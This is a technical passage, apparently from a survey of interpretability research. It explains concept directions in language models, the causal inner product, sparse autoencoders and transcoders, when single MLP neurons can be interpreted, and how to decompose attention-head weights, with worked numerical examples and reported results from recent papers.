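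Park, Choe and Veitch defined a direction for a concept by averaging such differences over word pairs. For male and female, the pairs included "king" and "queen" and "actor" and "actress". They did this for 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. For 26 of them, the difference for a pair left out of the average aligned with the concept's direction better than the differences for random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, as in "bus" and "seats".

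The method needs pairs of single-token words, which limits what it can find. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that truthfulness and sycophancy have no obvious word pairs, and that "king" and "queen" differ not only in gender but also in their first letter and their place in a deck of cards. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of these unrelated differences. The directions have a guaranteed meaning only at the last layer. Applying the unembedding to earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, usually gives sensible words only in the last few layers.

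### Which angles mean anything

Park, Choe and Veitch also asked whether we can learn anything about two concepts from the angle between their directions. They concluded that training does not single out the ordinary way of measuring angles. The training loss depends only on the products u·h, where u is an unembedding and h is a final vector. Multiplying every unembedding by an invertible matrix A, and every final vector by the inverse transpose of A, leaves all these products unchanged but can change almost any angle.

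This is consistent with the earlier result that RMSNorm fixes angles in the residual stream of an existing model. The argument from the loss shows that nothing in the training objective rewards the model for making those angles match similarities in meaning.

Their proposal is to choose a measure of angle that does match meaning in one respect. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays the same, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is one under which the directions of separable concepts are perpendicular. To find one, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary: learning that a randomly chosen word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

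⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b,

where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors.

Take a vocabulary of four words in a plane:

king = (−2, −1), queen = (0, −1), roi = (0, 1), reine = (2, 1).

The step from male to female is (2, 0) in both languages, and the step from English to French is (2, 2) for both genders. The ordinary angle between these steps is 45 degrees. The covariance matrix is [2 1; 1 1], and its inverse is [1 −1; −1 2]. Multiplying the inverse by (2, 2) gives (0, 2). The dot product of (0, 2) and (2, 0) is zero, so the two concepts are perpendicular under the causal inner product.

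The inverse covariance also converts a direction for reading into a direction for steering. Multiplying the inverse covariance by (2, 0) gives (2, −2). Adding half of this, (1, −1), to the final vector raises the scores of "queen" and "reine" by 1 and lowers those of "king" and "roi" by 1, so the balance between the languages doesn't change. Adding (1, 0) would raise "reine" by 2, lower "king" by 2 and leave the other two scores unchanged, which would make the output more French as well as more female. Park, Choe and Veitch tried the conversion on Llama 2 with the prompt "Long live the". As they increased the strength of the male-to-female direction, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

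The causal inner product is the same in every coordinate system, including those that change ordinary angles. If an invertible matrix A multiplies every unembedding, the covariance matrix becomes A Cov(u) Aᵀ, and the A's cancel in the product. But other inner products also make separable concepts perpendicular. That requirement leaves d numbers free, and Park, Choe and Veitch set them all to 1 without a principle for doing so.

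#### Does the causal inner product capture meaning?

In Llama 2, most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under both the causal inner product and the ordinary one. The difference was clearer in Gemma-2B, where only the causal inner product made them nearly perpendicular.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry* disputes what this shows. It examines later work that applied the same transformation to categories and hierarchies of concepts in Gemma-2B. The transformation also made joy perpendicular to sadness, and it made categories filled with random words perpendicular too. The same pattern appeared even with random, untrained unembeddings. Two random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so we should expect near-perpendicularity by default.

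The joy and sadness result is debatable, since opposites have a lot in common, but the result for untrained unembeddings is hard to dismiss. Finding two concepts perpendicular under this inner product is weak evidence that the model has organised them. Concepts that remain related, such as the block of verb forms in Llama 2, are more informative, but even these need a control. If "add", "adds" and "adding" had perpendicular vectors of equal length, the steps from "add" to the other two would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5, just because both start from "add".

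Acharya and colleagues tested whether the causal inner product helps predict a concept's direction in one language from its direction in another, across 17 models and four language pairs. Using the unembedding covariance beat a plain alignment in 50.3 percent of comparisons, and a fake covariance with the same variances along random directions beat it in 51.0 percent. Neither gave a useful improvement, so the test is evidence against using the causal inner product for this prediction, but it is only weak evidence about whether separable concepts are perpendicular.

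A second finding from the same experiments fits the theory better. On average, half the squared length of a concept direction taken from activations lay in the unembeddings' lowest-variance directions, which together account for only 7 percent of their variance. For random directions, the figure was 24 percent. Subtraction could produce this pattern by cancelling what paired words share, but directions from probes and sparse autoencoders also showed it. Differences between unembedding vectors showed the opposite pattern. Under the theory, directions for reading and steering should differ in roughly this way, because multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks high-variance components and enlarges low-variance ones.

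### Is the prediction a privileged basis?

Two papers from August 2026 use the output to organise the whole residual stream. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, calls the unembedding "a privileged set of directions in an otherwise arbitrary space". He trained 12-layer models with 125 million parameters and applied the unembedding to what each attention or MLP step added to the stream. He then measured the angle between the resulting token scores and the model's final scores. For attention, the angle was between 75 and 96 degrees in every layer. For the MLPs, it stayed near 85 degrees through most of the model and fell to about 55 at the end.

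Angles near 90 degrees are expected in a large space, but Oskin also tested the effect of changing them. Rotating the attention values 10 degrees towards the output directions increased the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. The ratio was only 1.05 when each token kept its own rotated value instead of attention averaging the values over tokens. So the extra loss came from mixing predictions that belong to different positions. This is good evidence that a direction's relation to the output affects how the model works, at least at this small scale.

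In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda used one direction at a time, the unembedding vector of the token the model was about to predict. Guda removed the component along this direction from each activation, then sorted the remaining directions by how much the activations varied along them across prompts. Guda then scrambled some of these directions at every step while ten models continued a story. Scrambling the directions of greatest variance changed the output after 1.2 tokens on average, compared with 5.6 for the next group and 22.9 for a random group of 12 directions.

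It isn't clear how much of this depends on the prediction. The predicted token's direction lay 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variance, so removing that direction would hardly change those axes. Ordinary sorting by variance might give nearly the same groups and delays. Guda compared the geometry with ordinary sorting, which reproduced 80 percent of one gradient on the simplest prompts but only 46 percent on the most varied. Guda has not yet repeated the analysis with other reference tokens, and lists this as a missing control. The analysis also uses the token's unembedding vector, whose direction changes if the same vector is added to all the unembeddings.

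Neither paper identifies a privileged basis. A single direction doesn't determine the other axes, which can still rotate around it, and this direction changes whenever the prediction does. Guda agrees that it is a single direction and not a basis. The full set of unembeddings is not a basis either, because it contains far too many vectors. Oskin's models have 50,257 of them in 768 dimensions. They normally span the whole space, so almost every direction has at least some effect on the output, and "off-axis" can only mean that a component has little effect on the current prediction.

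The output directions also don't determine how the model arranges its other directions. Oskin aligned two models trained from different random seeds by their unembeddings and found that their internal concept directions were still about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be. The output gives researchers privileged directions with a known function, but they have to find the rest by other means.

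### Learned dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither labels nor output words. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and tries to rebuild each activation from a few of them. For an activation h, it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), then ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder matrix W_enc first takes one reading for every direction in the dictionary. The function σ sets most of the readings to zero. It can be a ReLU, or a rule such as TopK, which keeps only the k largest. The entries of z that remain are the strengths of the active directions. The decoder matrix W_dec holds the directions themselves, one per column, and adds them up in those strengths to give the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

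|h − ĥ|² + α × (penalty on z),

where the penalty, often the sum of the entries of z, keeps the number of active entries small. TopK doesn't need it. Researchers call the entries of z latents, and usually hope that each one corresponds to a feature. A related tool, the transcoder, predicts an MLP layer's output instead of rebuilding its own input.

A dictionary can hold more directions than there are dimensions, as in the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees in a plane. An SAE that uses those directions in both its encoder and its decoder, with a ReLU and no biases, reconstructs the activation exactly when one feature is present. When two are present at equal strength, the reconstruction has half the correct length. The method therefore depends on features being rare enough that few occur together. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* finds that, when this holds, the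 number of features a model can store and read linearly can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

An SAE doesn't need privileged axes in the residual stream. If a rotation R turns every activation, we can rotate the decoder's directions by R and undo R in the encoder. The latents are then exactly the same, and so is the loss, because a rotation preserves the length of the error. Yao and colleagues point out that the latents could survive any invertible change of coordinates, but the loss would not, since stretching the space makes some errors count for more. The nonlinearity acts on the latents, so it privileges the dictionary's axes and not the stream's. (Training with Adam could still reach a different dictionary in rotated coordinates, much as it might with a different seed.)

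#### What the dictionary leaves out

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) describes 96 SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, differing only in their random starting weights. Each had 16,384 latents for the 768 residual entries. With 64 latents active per token, the reconstructions explained 89 percent of the variance in the activations. The unexplained 11 percent may be noise or may include something later layers use, and explained variance can't distinguish the two.

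They also compared several types of SAE, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. The table counts a latent as stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and as unstable if one appeared in at most 5 percent.

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
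| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU version was the most reproducible but left the most unexplained. More active latents made TopK reconstructions better and the dictionary less stable.

#### Splitting and absorption

The latents an SAE learns also depend on its size. A larger SAE may replace one general latent with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a related problem, absorption, using the example of one latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". Because the sparsity rule favors activating one latent over two, the "lion" latent can include the L direction in its own, and the general latent then does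 not activate on "lion". Someone who looked at the general latent's other examples would reasonably label it "starts with L" and be wrong about when it activates.

#### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and 30 percent on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 latents. When they used nine seeds for the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the latents in an SAE still appeared in none of the others. Some of these latents had clear meanings, so a single run can miss interpretable features.

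The results for GPT-2 show less instability than those for Llama, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a smaller dictionary. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Removing unstable latents did less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Even with longer training, about 8 percent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

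Arbitrary choices of axes within a subspace may explain part of this. The directions of the unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 of the true features pointed in general directions and 20 shared a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Several sets of directions within such a plane evidently reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the seed determines which set the SAE learns. In that case, the subspace is a better unit to interpret than any single latent in it.

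#### Dictionaries for random models

A convincing description of a latent is weaker evidence of what the model learned than it seems. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs also produce plausible features in transformers with random weights. The input text has patterns, and a random network preserves some of them in its activations.

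*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared partly random SAEs with fully trained ones. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at predicting a label from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing the model's behaviour by editing latents. Scores on the standard benchmarks therefore depend little on the part of the dictionary that training is supposed to learn.

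Reproducibility across SAE seeds distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than automatic descriptions of the latents do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that recurred across seeds collapsed, even though the descriptions could still score well. Training a second SAE with another seed is therefore a useful check before naming a latent. This check can't show that the model uses the direction, since a pattern in the text could recur in every dictionary without affecting any later layer. To test that, the researcher has to change the latent and see whether the output changes as its description predicts.

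## Deciding when single MLP neurons can be interpreted

The nonlinearity fixes the axes of MLP neurons, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron represents. Two papers from 2026 suggest that most researchers gave up on interpreting single neurons too early, at least in the later layers of a model. For several years, they had thought that a neuron usually represents several unrelated things, and had looked for better units to interpret.

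### Why features align with neurons only some of the time

Training favors aligning a feature with a neuron when the network needs the neuron's nonlinearity to process that feature. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of a feature x with two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Using separate neurons for each feature prevents different features from canceling. If one ReLU receives the sum of two features, the values 1 and −1 cancel, and the neuron gives the same output as when both features are absent.

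In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on this task to study superposition. With three features and six neurons, each feature got one neuron for its positive values and one for its negative values. They also trained a network with 100 features and 40 neurons. As in their simpler network with five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when features were common, but when features were rare, they shared neurons.

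Many of the shared neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. In one arrangement, a neuron has input weights of 2 and −0.5 for two features, and output weights of 0.5 and 2. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2 and it adds 1 to the first output. If the second feature is −1, the activation is only 0.5, but the neuron still adds 1 to the second output. Both contributions are correct, but the first feature also wrongly adds 4 to the second output, so another neuron has to cancel that. Someone who looked only at this neuron's strongest activations would conclude that it represents only the first feature. Elhage and colleagues noted that earlier studies of language models had found many neurons like this, with a clear theme at high activations and other meanings at low ones.

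### How neurons came to look like the wrong unit

A few months before the toy models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had tried to redesign the nonlinearity so that more features would align with neurons. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each entry of a vector by the softmax of the whole vector:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

The SoLU activation function turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature on one neuron therefore keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread evenly over four neurons keeps a quarter.

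SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller, as we would expect if ordinary models benefit from superposition. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU restored the lost performance. The researchers looked at 600 neurons from models with and without SoLU, spending a minute or two on each without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 percent to 60 percent. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the share was 42 percent with SoLU and 33 percent without.

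SoLU may have improved interpretability less than it appeared to. It shrinks features that are spread over many neurons, but LayerNorm can scale them back up. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the models still represented some features in small activations this way. They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability, because a neuron with one meaning at its strongest activations may have others at weaker ones.

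In 2023, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. The learned directions usually had clearer themes than the neurons. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. After results like these, researchers increasingly used learned dictionaries instead of neurons.

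Autoencoders were still awkward for explaining what an MLP computes. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that a direction found by an autoencoder typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They propose replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder, which has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. Each latent reads along its encoder direction and writes along its decoder direction. An MLP neuron also reads and writes along particular directions, so we can compare latents and neurons directly.

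### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a set of model parts that together produce some behaviour, such as choosing the right verb form. Researchers had found that circuits made from dictionary latents were much smaller than circuits made from a model's native coordinates. But Arora, Wu and colleagues noticed that earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, not its neurons (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026).

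Only one linear map separates an MLP's neuron activations from its output. If a is the vector of activations, the output is W_out a. If a neuron has an activation of 3 and writes along (1, −1, 2, 1), it adds (3, −3, 6, 3) to the output, so describing its effect takes all four output coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Arora and colleagues studied, the map turns 14,336 neuron activations into 4,096 output coordinates, and a single neuron can affect all 4,096.

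#### Finding and testing a circuit

Arora and colleagues tested the model on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured the difference between the two verbs' scores on four sentence templates, each with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs. Each pair had one sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject.

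They first estimated how much each coordinate contributed to the score difference, which is called attribution. The estimate multiplies the change in a coordinate between the paired sentences by the gradient of the score with respect to that coordinate. They kept the coordinates with the highest estimates and replaced all the others with their averages over the dataset, which is called mean ablation. They then ran the model and calculated

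faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated).

If the score difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated, and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 0.95.

The circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of output coordinates. Circuits made of autoencoder latents were at first somewhat smaller than the neuron circuits. Arora and colleagues closed that gap with a better attribution method, RelP, which computes the gradient while holding the attention weights, the normalisation and part of the MLP nonlinearity fixed. About 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness, counting a neuron separately at each token position. The model has 458,752 neurons at every position. They used RelP only to choose the neurons, and tested the circuits in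 the original model.

The 100-fold difference is strong evidence that the native neuron axes matter. The output contains only information already in the neuron activations, so the larger circuits must come from how the output coordinates mix that information. The comparison isn't quite a rotation control, because the two vectors have different numbers of coordinates. But the neuron vector is wider, so a signal spread evenly over each vector would need more neurons than output coordinates.

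#### How far the result extends

Arora and colleagues also tried choosing neurons without comparing paired sentences, and again needed far fewer neurons than output coordinates. They found a similar difference in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two of Google's open models. But all these tests used simple sentences from the same four templates, and such sentences may need fewer neurons than ordinary text.

A small circuit can also contain neurons with more than one meaning. A neuron that responds to plural subjects, citations and Korean text could still be useful for subject-verb agreement, because the test sentences contain no citations or Korean.

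A second experiment gives better evidence about single neurons. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used attribution to select 257 neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of any group but one changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model give the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron turned the answer from a capital into a state. These neurons have causal roles that match their descriptions. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, so the experiment doesn't show that most neurons in a circuit are so easy to understand.

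### Each gated neuron can have two meanings

Some neurons look polysemantic only because researchers combine their positive and negative activations. One neuron in the agreement circuit had negative activations on English plural subjects and, less consistently, positive activations on Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of "to be able to".

The structure of a gated MLP explains how this happens. A gated neuron computes

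activation = σ(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x),

where σ is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. The activation can therefore be large only if the gate, w_gate · x, is positive, but the other factor can have either sign.

Suppose w_gate is (1, 0) and w_up is (0, 1). The input (3, 3) has a dot product of 3 with each, so the activation is about 9. The input (3, −3) gives about −9. These two inputs are perpendicular, so they may represent unrelated features. In general, the neuron's strongest positive activations come from inputs near w_up + w_gate, and its strongest negative ones from inputs near w_gate − w_up. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) therefore treat every gated neuron as two features. They found that w_gate and w_up were usually nearly perpendicular, and that strong positive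 and strong negative activations were about equally common.

Which side counts as positive is only a convention, but a description that covers just one side misses half of what the neuron does.

### Transcoders rediscover many neurons

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported that 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters had learned many of the models' neurons. If neurons were poor units, we would not expect transcoders to learn many of them.

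A latent counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. Matches this close don't happen by chance, because in a space with 2,560 dimensions, the best match among 20,480 random directions would rarely exceed 0.1.

The table shows some of their results with a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the first and second halves of each model. A latent counts towards the activation share each time it is active.

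| Model | Share of latents, second half | Share of activations, first half | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries, but they are active much more often than other latents. At a layer two thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6, they accounted for more than half of all activations in most transcoders, and for 83 percent in Gemma 3 27B. Their share often increases with depth. In Gemma 3 4B, it was close to zero in the earliest layers. In Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, however, neuron features were more active in the first half of the model.

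#### Stability across training runs

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. With about 32,000 latents, 94 percent of the neuron features reappeared in the other run, compared with about 9 percent of the remaining latents. With a million latents, the figures were about 91 and 1 percent.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neuron features are the only latents that correspond reliably to something in the MLP. Their results with another type of transcoder, JumpReLU, don't fully support this. One with about 262,000 latents had 67,000 that recurred across seeds but only 13,000 neuron features, so most of its stable latents must represent something else. They acknowledge that they can't explain these latents.

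The starting point of training also affects the result. In a TopK transcoder, neuron features moved far from their random starting directions, while the other latents stayed much closer, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to theirs. Some of the instability may therefore come from incomplete training. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started a transcoder's encoder at the neuron directions, the share of latents with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent. Some alignment with neurons can evidently be left over from the starting point, so it doesn't always show that training moved the latent toward the neuron.

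#### Matching the model's behaviour

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output well and still compute it differently. One way to check is to compare their Jacobians, which describe how each output responds to small changes in the input. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The similarity was the same when only the transcoder's neuron features were kept, and about 0.05 when only its other latents were. This suggests that the neuron features account for most of the transcoder's local agreement with the MLP, although it doesn't test larger changes to the input.

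Shabalin and Piotrowski then removed the transcoder and kept only the most active neurons at each token, typically 32 to 128 per layer. They compared the results using reconstruction error, which measures how much of the MLP's output the replacement misses, and KL divergence, which measures how much the replacement changes the model's next-token probabilities.

Without correction, pruning the neurons in Gemma 3 4B gave a high KL divergence and a reconstruction worse than always predicting the average output. Training a linear map to correct the pruned output brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but the reconstruction error remained substantially higher than theirs. The same happened in other models. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs may therefore have little effect on the model's predictions.

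This comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, while transcoders are ordinarily trained only to reconstruct the output. The result shows that a few dozen strongly active neurons contain most of the information the model needs, but not that neurons alone are a better replacement than a transcoder with the same extra training.

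### What single neurons miss

Neurons are easiest to interpret when they are strongly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten text excerpts that activated one neuron and ten that activated another, then asked it to match a new excerpt to the right neuron. They repeated the test with transcoder latents. The neurons did about as well as the latents when all the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but their accuracy fell noticeably more than the latents' when the excerpts came from the full range of activations.

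Neurons also rarely represent very specific features. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health", in the first six layers of two models. For each pair, they found the neuron and the transcoder latent that best detected it, then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the text contained the pair in 75.6 percent of cases for latents and 0.0 percent for neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7 and 0.6 percent.

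The neurons still contained information about the word pairs. In Gemma 3 4B, a classifier using eight neurons detected the pairs with an average AUC of at least 0.98. A neuron can help detect "social security" even if that phrase is not its main meaning. The transcoder's training matters too, since a standard TopK transcoder for the Qwen model matched only 2.6 percent of the pairs.

Neurons did better on broader concepts. In each of eight models, the best single neuron had an average AUC 0.01 to 0.07 higher than the best single latent on 113 classification tasks covering subjects such as sentiment, programming languages and toxicity. Such a neuron is useful for detecting a property, but as the word pairs show, it doesn't necessarily represent only that property.

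#### Meanings shared between neurons

Sometimes several polysemantic neurons have a clear meaning together. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active. One also responded to "transparent", another to other colours, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had latents that activated most strongly only on the word "red", and the decoder directions of two of them were close to weighted sums of a few neurons. In this case, the transcoder latents had a simpler description than any of the neurons.

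It is harder to establish whether the model itself uses such a combination as a unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B that is important for addition. They found 87 relevant transcoder latents, 63 of them closely aligned with neurons. Removing the contributions of those 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 75.2 percent. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as probable artefacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6 percent, so the 24 seem to matter when the aligned latents are gone, and testing each group separately is not enough to dismiss them.

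### Splitting a neuron's weights by vocabulary

A researcher can also try to separate a neuron's meanings by examining its weights. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, April 2026) introduced ROTATE, a method that does this without running the model on any text.

Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the neuron has a clear meaning, a few related tokens should score much higher than the rest, so the scores should have high kurtosis. The architecture privileges the token axes but not the residual coordinates. Avrahamy and colleagues found that neurons already known to represent single concepts tended to have higher kurtosis than other neurons in the same layers.

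ROTATE searches for directions v that have high kurtosis over the vocabulary but remain close to the neuron's weight vector w. It minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cosine similarity of v and w,

where λ controls how much the kurtosis matters. After finding one direction, it excludes the tokens that contributed most and searches again, up to 50 times per weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

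The channels were tested by using a language model to describe each one, then generating texts that matched the description and texts that didn't. In Llama 3.1 8B, the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others for 71 percent of channels in layer 18 and 58 percent in layer 22. Directions from existing autoencoders passed the same test at most 49 percent of the time. In Gemma 2 2B, 46 to 47 percent of channels passed, compared with 33 to 37 percent of the autoencoder directions.

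They also removed single channels from neurons' output weights and used the model to turn the remaining weights into text. The tokens associated with a removed channel became 87 to 90 percent less frequent, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent. A similar test on the input weights also separated the channels, but this result followed partly from how the test was set up. The researchers assigned each text to the channel most aligned with its activation vector, so removing that channel should lower the neuron's response to the text.

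Channels can also improve descriptions of whole neurons. Descriptions built from channels beat a leading example-based method in 63 to 69 percent of comparisons on inputs ranked 100th to 500th by how strongly they activated a neuron. These inputs are still among those that activate the neuron most strongly, so weak activations remain largely untested. ROTATE may also miss meanings that don't correspond to particular words, such as a position within a line, because it looks for clusters of tokens.

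### Working with neurons in practice

A sensible first step for a gated MLP is to separate each neuron's positive and negative activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping the 64 or so strongest activations at each token. A fixed cutoff on activation size would work less well, because typical sizes can grow tenfold between early and late layers.

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly are a good source of hypotheses, but a description based on them should be presented as covering only strong activations. Examples from the middle of the range can show whether it also fits weaker activations. Even a good description of the text that activates a neuron may miss what the neuron does in a particular task. In an addition experiment, Arora and colleagues found a neuron that an automatic description associated with years ending in 7 and US presidents. Its contribution to the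 model's answers closely tracked whether the sum ended in 7. Changing a neuron's activation during a task can reveal such a role.

Single neurons are a better starting point in later layers than in early ones. A transcoder is more useful for early layers, for specific features such as word pairs, or when several active neurons seem to share a meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four latents per MLP neuron. It helps to check whether a latent copies a single neuron and whether it reappears when the transcoder is trained with another random seed. If neither is true, we have little reason to think the latent is part of the model.

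These recommendations come mostly from dense models, which use the same MLP for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which a router selects a few of many small MLPs for each token. They have far more neurons, so each could be more specific. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture of experts, the best neuron's strongest example contained the target word pair 20.1 percent of the time, compared with almost never in the dense models. In these models, a researcher should try interpreting the neurons before training a dictionary, because even a large dictionary may have barely more latents than the layer has neurons.

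## Choosing coordinates for an attention head

Suppose entry 17 of a head's value vector is large whenever the text mentions a person. This pattern depends on the coordinates used to store the head's weights. We can multiply the value vectors by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the head's output weights. The model's outputs stay the same, but the new entry 17 may respond to something else.

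Four things about the head don't change when we do this. One is the attention pattern, the weight Aᵢⱼ that position i puts on each position j. The others are the QK matrix, the OV matrix and the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position i, which is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the normalised residual vector at position j. (In a model with RoPE, there is a separate QK matrix for each distance between two tokens.)

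Some useful quantities can be computed directly from these matrices. Bento measures how much a head's QK matrix changes with distance. It averages the squared size of the change over a range of distances, then divides by the squared size of the matrix at distance zero. This ratio is the same in every permitted coordinate system. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, it was low for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. The ratio's rank correlation with scores on a test of induction behaviour ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were all among the lowest 7 to 30 percent of heads, depending on the model, so a low ratio narrows the search for induction heads but isn't enough to identify them.

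To describe what a head moves, we need directions in the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a head's OV matrix is 768 by 768, and its individual entries are as arbitrary as the residual axes they refer to. But everything the head moves passes through 64 value coordinates, so 64 pairs of directions are enough to describe the matrix completely. The head reads along one direction in each pair and writes along the other.

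### Singular vectors

The singular value decomposition (SVD), which Muon also relies on, supplies such pairs. It writes a matrix as a sum of simple steps:

W_OV x = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Each step reads the input along v, multiplies the reading by the singular value σ and writes the result along u. The reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses this decomposition to find what heads read and write in CLIP, a model that connects images with text.

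The example head from earlier had the OV matrix [3 0; 1 2]. If French points along (1, 0) and legal prose along (0, 1), the head moves French to (3, 1) and legal prose to (0, 2). Its SVD is

| Singular value | Reads along | Writes along |
|---|---|---|
| 3.26 | (0.96, 0.29) | (0.88, 0.47) |
| 1.84 | (−0.29, 0.96) | (−0.47, 0.88) |

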